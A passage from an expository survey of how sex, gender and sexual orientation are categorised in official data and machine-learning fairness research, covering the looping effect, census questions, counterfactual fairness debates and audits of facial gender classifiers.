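Believers in the diagnosis reject the first claim because they think undiagnosed cases existed in 1955, while sceptics reject it because they think there were no real cases even in 1985. Both groups can accept the second claim. Hacking considers the first kind of claim plainly false and the second true for what was then called high-functioning autism. Homosexuality looks more like autism in this respect, because people desired their own sex long before 1870 and historians dispute when that became a way to be a person.

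The looping effect can occur even when a condition has a fixed cause. Hacking accepts that some set of genes may turn out to cause most cases of autism. The lives of autistic people would still change with the diagnosis.

Governments can also start a loop. In *Hacking and Human Kinds*, Lambert points to Hacking's claim that nineteenth-century officials helped create the suicide note by classifying the motives for suicide.

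Looping can also spoil data. In *Rainbow Trap*, Guyan (2025) retells an episode that the theorist Sandy Stone documented. Harry Benjamin, an American doctor, published the signs he looked for before approving sex reassignment surgery. Applicants passed his book around and repeated its descriptions to their doctors. Researchers took the close match between patients and Benjamin's description as evidence that his classification was correct, and needed several years to realise that the patients matched it because they knew what the book said.

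### Sedgwick, Warner and Cohen

Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick, a literary scholar and one of the founders of queer theory, built on Foucault in *Epistemology of the Closet* (1990). She observed that people's sexual tastes differ in many ways, but only the sex of the partner came to define "sexual orientation". She thought it was misguided to search for the date when the modern idea of the homosexual emerged, because old and new ideas exist side by side. Many people believe both that homosexuals are a small, fixed minority and that anyone might be susceptible to same-sex desire. People who build a dataset with a column for orientation adopt the first belief, usually without stating it.

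Michael Warner introduced "heteronormativity" in a 1991 essay, *Fear of a Queer Planet*. He took from Foucault an interest in how norms work through ordinary institutions. For Warner, "queer" gets its critical force by opposing the normal and not just the heterosexual. Nichols notes that heteronormativity in this sense covers much more than the treatment of people who call themselves lesbian, gay or bisexual. For example, a benefits form might have one space for a husband and one for a wife. Everybody gets the same form, so a comparison of how officials handle gay and straight applicants might find no difference.

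The political scientist Cathy Cohen thought queer politics had misapplied this insight. In *Punks, Bulldaggers, and Welfare Queens* (1997), she criticised activists for dividing the world into queers and heterosexuals, as if all heterosexuals had power. Politicians condemn the sexuality and family of a poor Black single mother on welfare even if she is heterosexual. Cohen wanted coalitions based on people's shared position in relation to power. She did not want activists to give up identity categories, because race, class and gender explain why the mother and a wealthy white gay man stand in such different positions. Her argument favours more detailed data, because records of only one category would miss this difference.

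### The 1973 vote on homosexuality

In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association published the first edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. From 1970 gay activists disrupted the association's meetings. In December 1973 its trustees voted to remove homosexuality as such from the manual, leaving a narrower diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation. Opponents forced a referendum in 1974, in which 58% of voters upheld the decision.

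The activists wanted to remove a label that employers used to justify firing people and doctors used to justify trying to cure them. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, wanted a consistent definition of disorder. He proposed that a disorder must regularly cause distress or impair functioning, and many homosexuals had neither problem. Psychoanalysts such as Charles Socarides believed that homosexuality came from a disturbed childhood. They feared that patients would lose treatment, and they accused the association of giving in to pressure.

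The vote also had evidence behind it, though critics still cite it as proof that psychiatric categories are mere politics. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had given personality tests to 30 gay and 30 straight men, none of them psychiatric patients. Experts who did not know which men were which could not tell the two groups apart. Neither her study nor the vote settled what causes homosexuality. On a chart, diagnoses of homosexuality would nearly disappear in the 1970s only because the manual had changed.

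### Facebook's menu

In February 2014 Facebook offered its American users about 50 gender options besides male and female, and let them choose a pronoun. A year later it let them type in their own gender. Nichols puts the later total at more than 70. The company said it wanted users to be able to present their authentic selves. Focus on the Family, a Christian organisation, replied that humanity is divided into male and female.

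The media scholar Rena Bivens studied the software behind Facebook's gender menu in *The Gender Binary Will Not Be Deprogrammed* (2017) and found that Facebook still reduced the custom options to a binary for the benefit of advertisers. A user could therefore have one gender on her profile and another in the system that chose her adverts. An auditor studying how Facebook distributed job adverts, for example, would need the gender used by the advertising system but could see only the one on the profile.

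A longer menu also doesn't show that there are more kinds of people. Users may have been describing themselves in these words for years, or some may have found a word on a list and adopted it, as Hacking would expect. Nichols discusses a popular guide from 2016 that opens with 105 terms and is meant for readers "looking for their label". To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask the same people how they describe themselves before and after they saw the list.

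### The census question on gender identity

In 2021 the census of England and Wales asked for the first time, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" The question was voluntary and only for people aged 16 and over. About 45.7 million people, or 94% of that age group, answered it. The Office for National Statistics reported that 262,000 people, or 0.5% of the age group, answered no. Of these, 118,000 did not write in a gender identity.

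The ONS wanted a first official count to help public services plan and to monitor discrimination, and LGBT organisations had campaigned for one. Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, noticed that the highest rates were in places like Newham and Brent in London, ahead of Brighton, which is known for its gay and trans population. Rates were also higher among people who spoke English poorly. He argued that many of them had misunderstood the question, and that bad figures could send services to the wrong places.

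Small error rates can greatly distort the count of a rare group. If one in a thousand respondents had ticked "no" by mistake, about 45,700 people would have been wrongly counted as trans, or 17% of the total. The same error rate among trans people would leave only a few hundred uncounted.

Scotland's 2022 census asked people more directly whether they considered themselves trans or had a trans history, and 0.44% said yes. That is close to the English total and gives it some support, but the detailed local figures that planners in Newham need could still be wrong. The ONS later accepted that some respondents had probably misread the question. In September 2024 it asked the statistics regulator to withdraw the figures' accreditation, and they became "official statistics in development", though the ONS did not change the numbers.

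### When the same person gives a different answer

Most records describe a person at only one point in time. Guyan reports a study by the health economist Sean Urwin and colleagues that compared answers from a large British household survey in 2011–13 with answers from the same people in 2017–19. It found that 5.99% changed how they recorded their sexual orientation, which Guyan treats as a sign of how fluid such data are. However, 3.79 percentage points of that came from people moving into or out of "prefer not to say". Only about 2.2% gave two different substantive answers, with 1.08% moving from an LGBT category to heterosexual, 0.96% moving the other way, and 0.17% moving between LGBT categories.

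Even that group is hard to interpret, because some may have felt differently by the second interview, while others may have become more willing to tell an interviewer something they had long known. Guyan also cites the sociologist Steven Epstein's point that people fall into different groups depending on whether they are asked what they call themselves, whom they have sex with or whom they desire. In the 1980s, American health researchers introduced the category "men who have sex with men" because HIV risk depended on what men did, regardless of what they called themselves.

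Official categories can also change while the people they describe stay the same. NHS England's standard for recording sexual orientation used to include an option for patients attracted to neither gender. A 2017 revision removed this option and merged the existing records into "other", so asexual patients no longer appeared in the data as a separate group.

### Official definitions of sex since 2025

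American passports have shown a sex marker since the 1970s. From 1992 the State Department let applicants change it with proof of surgery, and from 2010 with a doctor's letter. From 2021 they could choose M or F themselves, and X became available in 2022. After President Trump's order of January 2025, which defines sex by reproductive cells, the department went back to recording sex at birth. Trans applicants sued, and a federal judge blocked the policy. In November 2025 the Supreme Court let it take effect while the case continued, reasoning that the government was "merely attesting to a historical fact". The sex column in passport data from 2005, 2023 and 2026 therefore contains three different variables.

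The administration says that its definition protects women's spaces and keeps federal records accurate. The applicants want to travel safely, without a document that reveals to every border guard that they are trans. Both sides can be right about these consequences, because a marker that accurately records sex at birth may be useless for recognising the person who holds the document. The order binds federal agencies but cannot change laws passed by Congress.

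The UK Supreme Court's definition applies only to the Equality Act. The ruling left the Gender Recognition Act in place, so a gender recognition certificate still changes a person's legal sex for some other purposes, such as marriage. For Women Scotland, the group that brought the case, wanted places reserved for women on public boards to go to people who are biologically female. The Scottish government wanted certificate holders to have the status the certificate appeared to give them.

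Sociologist Alice Sullivan reviewed official data for the British government in March 2025 and recommended that public bodies record sex by default and ask about gender identity separately. Guyan quotes an argument she made with two colleagues, that the biological categories stay constant across societies because human reproduction depends on them. Guyan accepts that biological sex exists and sometimes matters a lot, but he disputes which bodily traits should define it and how much should follow from them. He also warns that an organisation that stops collecting data can look as though it has no problem.

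These changes in definition are not evidence that sex itself has changed, and Sullivan's argument doesn't depend on the definitions staying the same. But "biological sex" and "sex recorded at birth" are not quite the same variable. Barbin was registered as female at birth, but the doctor who examined Barbin in 1860 reported testicles, so a clerk would have entered F from the birth certificate but M from the medical report.

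## Arguments about gender as a variable in fairness research

Researchers in machine learning, law and philosophy have used these theories to question the use of gender as a variable in datasets. Some argue that a gender column treats gender as fixed, although people keep changing it. Others point out that datasets usually lack labels for gender identity and sexual orientation. Still others argue that it makes no sense to ask how a system would have treated a woman if only her sex had been different. These arguments are largely independent of one another.

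### Identity as something people do

DeepMind researchers Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, argue that identity is something people do, while machine-learning models treat it as a fixed fact about them. Their case draws on Butler and the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, and has roughly five steps:

1. People form their identities through repeated dealings with other people.
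2. The way people use an identity, for example to find friends or to exclude others, changes what that identity is.
3. A model takes its identity categories from a dataset that someone built for a particular purpose, and the people it classifies can't change them.
4. Models now play a part in so much of daily life that they hold those categories in place, along with the inequalities attached to them.
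5. Fairness methods use the same kind of categories, so they repeat the mistake.

Lu and colleagues call the loop in the first two steps "autopoiesis", a word the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972 for living cells, which keep producing their own parts. In the loop, for example, a woman who starts to call herself a lesbian may make friends through that label, and over time she and her friends may change what they mean by it. In a model, the influence runs only from the categories to the people.

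The fifth step is the claim that fairness methods wrongly treat identity as discrete, static and essential. Two invented employees illustrate the first two faults. Alice thinks of herself as "mostly straight", but the dataset records her as heterosexual. Bob says he is heterosexual in a workplace survey but looks only for men on a dating app. Bob is a weak example of a changing identity, since he may know that he is gay and not want his employer to know. An audit based on the survey would still put him in the wrong group.

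The third step is too strong. Developers can change a model's categories, as Facebook changed its menu. A more accurate claim is that the people in the data usually have little influence over when this happens. The fourth step is a prediction about society that Lu and colleagues don't test. A researcher could test it by comparing how quickly people's self-descriptions change on websites with fixed menus and those with free text.

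Lu and colleagues consider categories unavoidable and don't want to abolish them. They also don't think a finer scale would solve the problem, and ask what equation could capture "how much of a woman" someone is.

### What their alternatives would require

One proposal by Lu and colleagues uses an actor-critic method, in which one part of a program chooses actions and another part estimates how much reward those actions will bring. The program would observe a person over time, together with other people's reactions, and its actions would be to choose an identity label for each situation. The reward might be the person's satisfaction with the label. Developers would have to ask people how satisfied they were or build a second model to estimate it. Lu and colleagues leave open how people would take part in the training and what the program would do with an identity it had never encountered.

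They also suggest a different kind of dataset, in which everyone in a community describes their own identity in free text and then describes everybody else's. A model trained on these descriptions could estimate how a particular observer would describe a particular person, and researchers could check whether outcomes were fair to the groups as each observer sees them. Ten people would produce a manageable 100 descriptions, but the 1,000 job applicants in the earlier example would have to write a million. Lu and colleagues accept that the model would work only for people like those who took part.

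The proposals also fit poorly with one of the paper's aims. Lu and colleagues hope that a more fluid representation might help people become "evasive, unprofitable subjects", but a program that tracks someone across situations needs far more surveillance than one that records each person as M or F. An employer checking whether it underpays women would also still have to decide whose descriptions to use.

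### Labels that nobody has

A year earlier, an overlapping DeepMind team had looked at a more practical problem. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out that most fairness measures can't cover sexual orientation or gender identity, because datasets seldom record them. Sometimes this is because nobody thought to ask, and sometimes because asking would break privacy law or endanger people. An outed employee may lose a job, and in some countries a gay person may face prison or death. Citing Butler, they add that both characteristics are fluid and depend on culture, so some characteristics are "fundamentally unmeasurable".

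The first two reasons make a strong case without relying on Butler's theory. Tomasev and colleagues describe a system for predicting which patients would benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. It flagged 46.4% of the men who later became infected and none of the women. The researchers could see this only because the records included sex, and an equally bad failure for trans patients would stay hidden if the records didn't show who was trans.

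The third reason is weaker. Blood pressure changes from hour to hour, but doctors can still measure it by noting the time and taking several readings. A survey can do the same with gender identity. Perhaps no single label fits a person at all times and in all company, but most audits don't need one.

### Methods that use no group labels

Tomasev and colleagues review several ways to protect groups that nobody has recorded. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In a simple version, the researcher chooses the smallest group worth protecting, as a share α of the population, and looks for the model settings θ that give

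min over θ of [ max over groups containing at least a share α of people of (average error in the group) ]

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants and α is 10%. Training then reduces the average error among the 100 applicants for whom the tool does worst, whoever they are. If that average is 0.3, no group of 100 or more can have a higher average error. This limit applies to gay applicants if there are at least 100 of them, and nobody has to identify them.

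Trans applicants are harder to protect in this way. At the census figure of 0.5%, only five of 1,000 applicants would be trans. With α at 0.5%, training would concentrate on the five largest errors, many of which would be due to chance. Like equalised odds, the method assumes the recorded outcomes are accurate, so it won't correct for managers who underrate gay staff.

Adversarially reweighted learning uses a second model to find regions of the recorded features where the first model makes many mistakes, and gives those regions more weight in training. It can protect a group only if the recorded features help identify the group's members. In a segregated city, a postcode may predict race well, but it is probably less useful for predicting who is bisexual.

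Individual fairness avoids groups by requiring a system to treat similar people similarly, but somebody has to define "similar". If a trans applicant has a two-year gap in her career because of medical treatment, the definition determines whether she counts as similar to an applicant with no gap. Tomasev and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would have to be designed carefully without knowing who belongs to the group, and would probably have to rely on many indirect clues.

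They also say that a model can't count as fair unless its makers explicitly account for LGBTQ+ people. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the relevant characteristics may be unmeasurable. A company could train a model by one of these methods, but without labels it couldn't find out whether gay applicants had benefited. It would need at least a small sample of volunteers willing to disclose their sexual orientation.

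### Counterfactual fairness

Suppose that a company does know the sex of its applicants. It might ask whether the system would have treated a particular woman differently if she had been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a definition. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and protected attribute a,

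P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. U stands for background factors that the attribute doesn't affect, and A←a′ means that the analyst sets the attribute to a′ and works out the consequences.

The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for what affects what. Suppose that women in some profession lose two years of experience on average to career breaks, and an analyst writes

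experience = U − 2 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

Anna has six years of experience, so her U is 8. The analyst then changes her sex to male and recalculates her experience as eight years. If the employer's software requires seven years, it rejects Anna but would have accepted her as a man, so it fails the test. A rule based on U would pass, because U is the same in both cases. Demographic parity compares only the selection rates of actual men and women.

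Kusner and colleagues tested the definition on records of 21,790 American law students. Predictions of first-year grades had a typical error of 0.92 or 0.93 when they met the definition, slightly higher than the 0.87 for predictions that used every variable. Switching a student's race changed the ordinary model's predictions, but switching sex hardly changed them because sex had little effect on grades and test scores in the causal model.

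These results are only as reliable as the equations, and Kusner and colleagues concede that data generally can't confirm the equations, because infinitely many sets fit the same observations. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Under one causal model, setting every applicant to female instead of male lowered the approval rate by as much as 45 percentage points, while under another the results were less sensitive to the switch. The paper calls the preference for one model over the other a normative judgment.

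### Whether anyone can change only the sex

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection to the method, denying that an analyst could switch sex while leaving everything else unchanged. By "sex" they mean the social grouping, and they cite Butler's 1988 essay, among other sources, for the view that social practices constitute such groupings.

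Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished when statisticians looked at each department separately, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Two invented departments can produce the same totals:

| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
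|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department that admits 60% | 120 | 72 | 75 | 45 |
| Department that admits 20% | 80 | 16 | 125 | 25 |
| Both | 200 | 88 (44%) | 200 | 70 (35%) |

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this kind of causal analysis, separates two routes from sex to admission, one through the choice of department and one direct. To isolate the direct route, an analyst might imagine that everybody applies to mathematics, then compare the admission rate if every form were marked "male" with the rate if every form were marked "female". In the invented example the difference is zero, so there is no direct discrimination.

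This calculation assumes what Pearl calls modularity: each causal link is a separate mechanism, so changing one leaves the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the links from sex aren't like that. In a society where math is, in their words, "a male-y thing", part of what it means to be a woman is that people expect you to study literature. On this view, the tendency to avoid mathematics is partly constitutive of the social category, meaning that it helps to make the category what it is. A cause, by contrast, is separate from its effect, as a thrown rock is from the window it breaks. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, being a woman would mean something different, and the analyst would have no reason to expect the direct link to stay the same.

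They make the same point about religion. If all Catholics started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, a modular diagram would keep "Catholic" and all its other effects unchanged, even though their church would hardly be the Catholic Church any more.

A second argument concerns why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but isn't discriminating in the sense that worries us, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Rejecting women is worse because it adds to a pattern of unequal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that an analyst who strips sex of its social meaning has removed what made the rejection wrongful.

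The modularity argument is strongest against large imagined changes, such as a world in which women and men choose the same departments, and much weaker against small ones. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher could tell an employer that one Catholic rejects papal infallibility and see what happens. This wouldn't change what it means to be Catholic, just as changing the name on one CV doesn't change what it means to be a woman.

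They also need some way to distinguish the parts of a category from its effects, but they leave open how to do so. If every pattern associated with women is part of being a woman, then so is low pay, and nobody could explain low pay by saying that employers discriminate against women.

### Replies to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann

A common suggestion is to vary perceived gender instead. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this for race in 2011, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe it as the predominant view in causal inference. An employer reading a CV sees a name and a work history, not the applicant's chromosomes or upbringing, and a researcher can easily change the name. In a well-known American experiment, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than the same CVs with Black-sounding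 names.

The proposal also handles mistaken perceptions. If an employer rejects a man called Leslie because she thinks he is a woman, his actual sex can't explain the rejection. Singh and Wodak (2024) argue that we must explain such cases in the same way as cases where the perception is correct. For race, they conclude that attitudes explain discrimination better than the victim's actual race does.

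Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) that this only moves the problem. They cite evidence that a racially marked name also affects how people read the rest of an application, such as the university or the home town. A woman's name may similarly make "assertive" sound like a fault, in which case the experimenter has changed more than one perception. This is a fair point about what the experiment isolates, but it matters little for an audit, because an auditor wants the test to detect whether employers judge the same word more harshly under a woman's name. Varying the name does leave out anything that happened before the application, such as women's choice of department.

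Mossé and colleagues prefer to describe the situation at two levels. A bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson disc. We can say that it pecks because the disc is crimson or because it is red, without treating these as competing causes. Changing a disc from red to blue always means changing one particular shade to another, which is harmless as long as the bird responds to all reds alike. Gender could similarly summarise many lower-level facts about bodies, clothes and social position. Changing someone's gender in the model would then mean changing some of those facts. Modularity has to hold within each level but not between them.

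The two-level model answers the charge of incoherence, but it works neatly only if the different ways of changing gender have roughly the same effect. If an employer reacts strongly to a woman's name but hardly at all to a degree from a women's college, "the effect of gender" is an average, and somebody has to choose the weights. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), suggested that counterfactual fairness may have to treat race and gender as biological attributes, but the two-level model shows that this isn't necessary.

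Other researchers have changed the counterfactual question about gender. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells a thought experiment about a pregnant woman whose job application fails. It seems hopeless to ask how she would have fared as a man, because this could mean that she had been born male or that she was now a pregnant man. The survey describes an approach that varies stand-ins for gender, such as names, and measures the average effect across a population. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep the protected attribute as it is and ask what different starting conditions would have led to a better outcome for the same person. One such condition might be an employer that offered childcare. Loftus was one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness.

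### Performative prediction

Computer scientists also use the word "performative", in a sense that only partly overlaps with Butler's. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, including Moritz Hardt of the equalised-odds paper, introduced "performative prediction" in 2020 for cases where a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. They write D(θ) for the data that result when somebody puts a model with settings θ to use. A model θ* is performatively stable if

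θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ*)

Here ℓ is the error on one case and E is the average. The model θ* has the smallest average error on the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

Suppose a bank predicts what share of a group will default on its loans, and charges the group more interest when it expects more defaults. The higher interest causes some defaults. If the default rate is 10% plus half of the predicted rate, a prediction of 10% leads to 15% defaulting. The bank retrains and predicts 15%, which leads to 17.5%, and further retraining moves the prediction towards 20%. At 20% the prediction matches the default rate, and the bank may believe it has discovered a fact about these borrowers. If it had predicted no defaults, only 10% would have defaulted, and its average squared error would have been 0.10 instead of 0.16.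 A stable prediction can therefore be accurate on average and still have a larger squared error than another prediction would have had.

Predictions that influence the outcomes they predict resemble gender in Butler's account. In both cases, people repeat something until it seems to have been there all along. Checking such a prediction against the data can't reveal the illusion, because the data already contain the prediction's effects. This could happen with gender in many ways. For example, an advertising system that shows nursing jobs mostly to women will collect more clicks from women, which will seem to confirm its predictions.

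However, the bank's definition of a default stays the same throughout, and only the number of defaults changes. Butler is concerned with how people come to count as women in the first place, which is closer to Hacking's looping effect, in which the classification itself changes. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that repetition is exact, apart from chance variation in the data, and prove that retraining converges if the data don't change too much in response to the model. Butler's account of change, by contrast, depends on inexact repetition. Finally, a company can measure how its predictions affect its customers by changing the predictions, but nobody can suspend gender norms to measure their effects.

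### A reading of the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Rethinking Bias and Fairness in AI Through the Lens of Gender Studies*, a November 2024 workshop paper, Nino and Lisi apply Butler's theory directly to COMPAS. They point out that its developers sorted offenders into eight male types and eight female types. One female type is about "family disorganization and inadequate parenting", while no male type mentions parenting. Two male types mention domestic violence, and no female type does.

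Nino and Lisi argue that the program helps to produce the criminals it describes by repeating old norms about men and women as if they were facts about defendants. They make a similar argument about race.

The list of types is useful because it shows that gender shaped the program before it scored anyone, which a comparison of men's and women's average scores wouldn't reveal. But we can't tell from the list alone whether the developers were repeating a stereotype or describing a real difference among the people in their data, and they may well have been doing both. Nino and Lisi also present no evidence that a defendant's type changes how judges treat her or how she sees herself, which is the part of their argument that depends on Butler. The main figure they cite, that Black defendants were 77% more likely to receive a high risk rating, comes from the news organisation ProPublica and concerns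 race.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) examines a narrower question about the same program: how would a woman's score change if she were male? The score tended to rise for women with few prior charges and fall for women with more than two. The paper gives a range for each of four groups of women, and two of the ranges include no effect. If the pattern is real, an average over all women could hide it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask what "if she were male" means, since police and prosecutors may treat men and women differently and so affect how many charges each has. Nino and Lisi don't provide an alternative calculation, but they recommend that developers work with social scientists, that AI ethics take account of how society constructs gender, and that independent committees keep checking systems after release. Someone could support the first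 and third recommendations without knowing Butler's work.

### Whether data science and queerness are compatible

Some critics think no repair will work. Os Keyes, who studies technology and gender, argued in "Counting the Countless" (2019) that trans lives depend on fluidity, context and autonomy, while data science reduces people to what can be counted. Keyes doubted that more inclusive categories would help, because they would bring more people under the control of the institutions that keep the records. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, argued more generally in "The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity" (2021) that machine learning can't handle how ambiguous and open-ended human behaviour is.

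Lu and colleagues reject this position. They agree that models have limits but think researchers have barely explored what is possible within those limits. Tomasev and colleagues are even more optimistic. They discuss how AI might help prevent suicide among young queer people or uncover censorship of queer writing, and they want more queer researchers to take part.

It's hard to derive incompatibility from Butler's theory, since a statistician can count women without supposing that they share an inner nature, just as one can count married couples. Keyes's stronger argument is about power, and the history gives it some support. The experts who examined the farm labourer at Lapcourt recorded him in great detail, but this didn't help him. But the argument is about particular institutions, and it applies much more strongly to a police database than to a survey that a trans organisation runs for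 its own members.

### Which conclusions need a moral premise

If Butler is right, a gender label doesn't refer to an inner cause of how a person acts. An auditor then has no good reason to assume that the label means the same thing in every setting. An auditor who tests a model by imagining a woman as a man should also be able to say what about her has changed. These conclusions apply to describing people and interpreting results, but the theory doesn't provide a way to decide which results are unfair.

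Lu and colleagues' objection to freezing needs a further premise. Someone who likes the present categories could accept the first four steps of their argument and be pleased that software holds those categories in place. To show that this person is wrong, Lu and colleagues would have to argue that people should be free to change how others classify them, or that the existing categories do harm. Tomasev and colleagues likewise assume that people have a claim not to be outed. Hardly anyone in their field would dispute this, but it does not follow from any theory of gender.

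Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that even a correct account of what sex is would not settle which ways of acting on it are wrong. Kohler-Hausmann had already said in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that a theory of discrimination needs both an account of the category and a moral theory of what is fair. Mossé and colleagues think the category can still be a cause, but they also hold that a test for discrimination requires moral choices.

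One of their examples is an experiment in which a man and a woman attend the same job interviews with identical CVs and identical answers. The experimenter has to decide what they wear. If both wear skirts and make-up, the experiment compares a man who breaks the norms for his gender with a woman who follows hers. If he wears a suit instead, it compares two people who follow the norms for their genders. Butler's theory explains why the skirt affects how people see him, but it doesn't determine which pair of applicants an employer ought to treat alike.

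The US Supreme Court also had to choose what to hold constant when changing a person's sex in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the case of a gay man who lost his job because of his sexual orientation. The majority held his attraction to men constant and compared him with a woman attracted to men. She would have kept her job, so they found that the employer had discriminated by sex. The dissenting justices held his attraction to the same sex constant and compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost her job. Researchers make the same choice when they test fairness by switching "he" to "she" in a sentence about someone's husband.

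## Audits of systems that read gender or sexuality from faces

Face-analysis software assigns a gender label from a photograph, whereas tests that replace "he" with "she" use a label someone else has supplied. In March 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used such software to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. Auditors have since measured how often the software is wrong and which people it misclassifies.

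### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The software finds the face and crops the picture around it. A neural network, which is a long series of adjustable calculations, then turns the pixels into a score for each label on a list. If the list is "female" and "male", with scores s_F and s_M, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

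P(female) = e^(s_F) / (e^(s_F) + e^(s_M))

Scores of 2.0 for female and 0.5 for male give an 82% probability of female and 18% of male. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so a face given a lower probability of female gets a higher probability of male. The network has no output for "neither" or "can't tell" unless the developers add one.

The developers choose the list of categories before training starts. They have people label thousands of photographs with those categories, and the network trains on the labels. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues studied databases of such photographs in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020) and criticised their makers for giving little thought to the history of the race and gender categories they used.

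*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) gives an example of a forced choice between genders. A classifier from the company Clarifai scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. Another Clarifai product, which labels whatever is in a picture and scores each label separately, returned "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904 for the same photograph. Making the two genders mutually exclusive is therefore a design decision, which Clarifai made differently in the two products.

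### Unequal errors in Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets contained mostly light-skinned people, and only 4.4% of the people in one US government benchmark were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded everyone's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into a lighter and a darker half. The table gives the percentage of each group that each system put in the wrong gender class.

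| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample but between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the system. A customer who saw only the last column could miss this and think Microsoft's product was good enough.

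The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so image quality could have explained the gap. To check, the researchers separately analyzed the results for the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of good and consistent quality. In this group, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

Buolamwini and Gebru doubted that skin colour was the whole cause of the errors. They suggested that skin colour may correlate with face shapes or "gender display norms" that were rare in the training photographs. A later analysis, which Scheuerman and colleagues cite, found that neither skin type nor hair length predicted the errors. Lips, eyes and cheeks mattered more, possibly because of make-up.

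*Gender Shades* used the vendors' two classes, female and male, although Buolamwini and Gebru called them reductionist. The vendors didn't explain whether "female" meant a gender identity or a biological sex. Annotators labeled each politician's gender based on name, title and appearance, so the study measured how often the vendors' classifiers agreed with perceived gender.

Buolamwini and Gebru proposed publishing accuracy for each subgroup and closing the gaps. The vendors did much of this within months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit hadn't covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group.

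### Keyes's case against building the systems

Os Keyes thinks the problem with these systems is their use of two gender classes, which a lower error rate doesn't change. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition that seven leading journals and conferences published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two values, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as a matter of visible bodily features. Among the papers mainly about gender, 82.1% treated it as a matter of visible bodily features.

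Keyes coded the papers alone, and some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a picture tagged as female showed "a man in a wig", which suggests that they hadn't considered other explanations. Keyes counted another paper as treating gender as unchangeable because it lists gender with age and race as "biological traits", which is weaker evidence. The figure for papers that treat gender as having two values is the most reliable, since a reader can check which labels a paper used.

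Keyes also found 12 studies of human-computer interaction that used this software, mostly to research social media. None mentioned trans people. One compared the software's labels with what Twitter users wrote about themselves. Of the users who called themselves a "wife", "mom" or similar, the software labelled 82% as female. Of those who used words such as "husband" or "dude", it labelled 86% as male.

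Adding photographs of trans people to the training data would not resolve Keyes's objection, because the system would still assign gender from outside. In Keyes's view, trans people's lives show that a person's own knowledge of their gender takes priority. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms" and advises developers not to build one. Keyes recommends instead that researchers ask people their gender and that advertisers look at what people buy.

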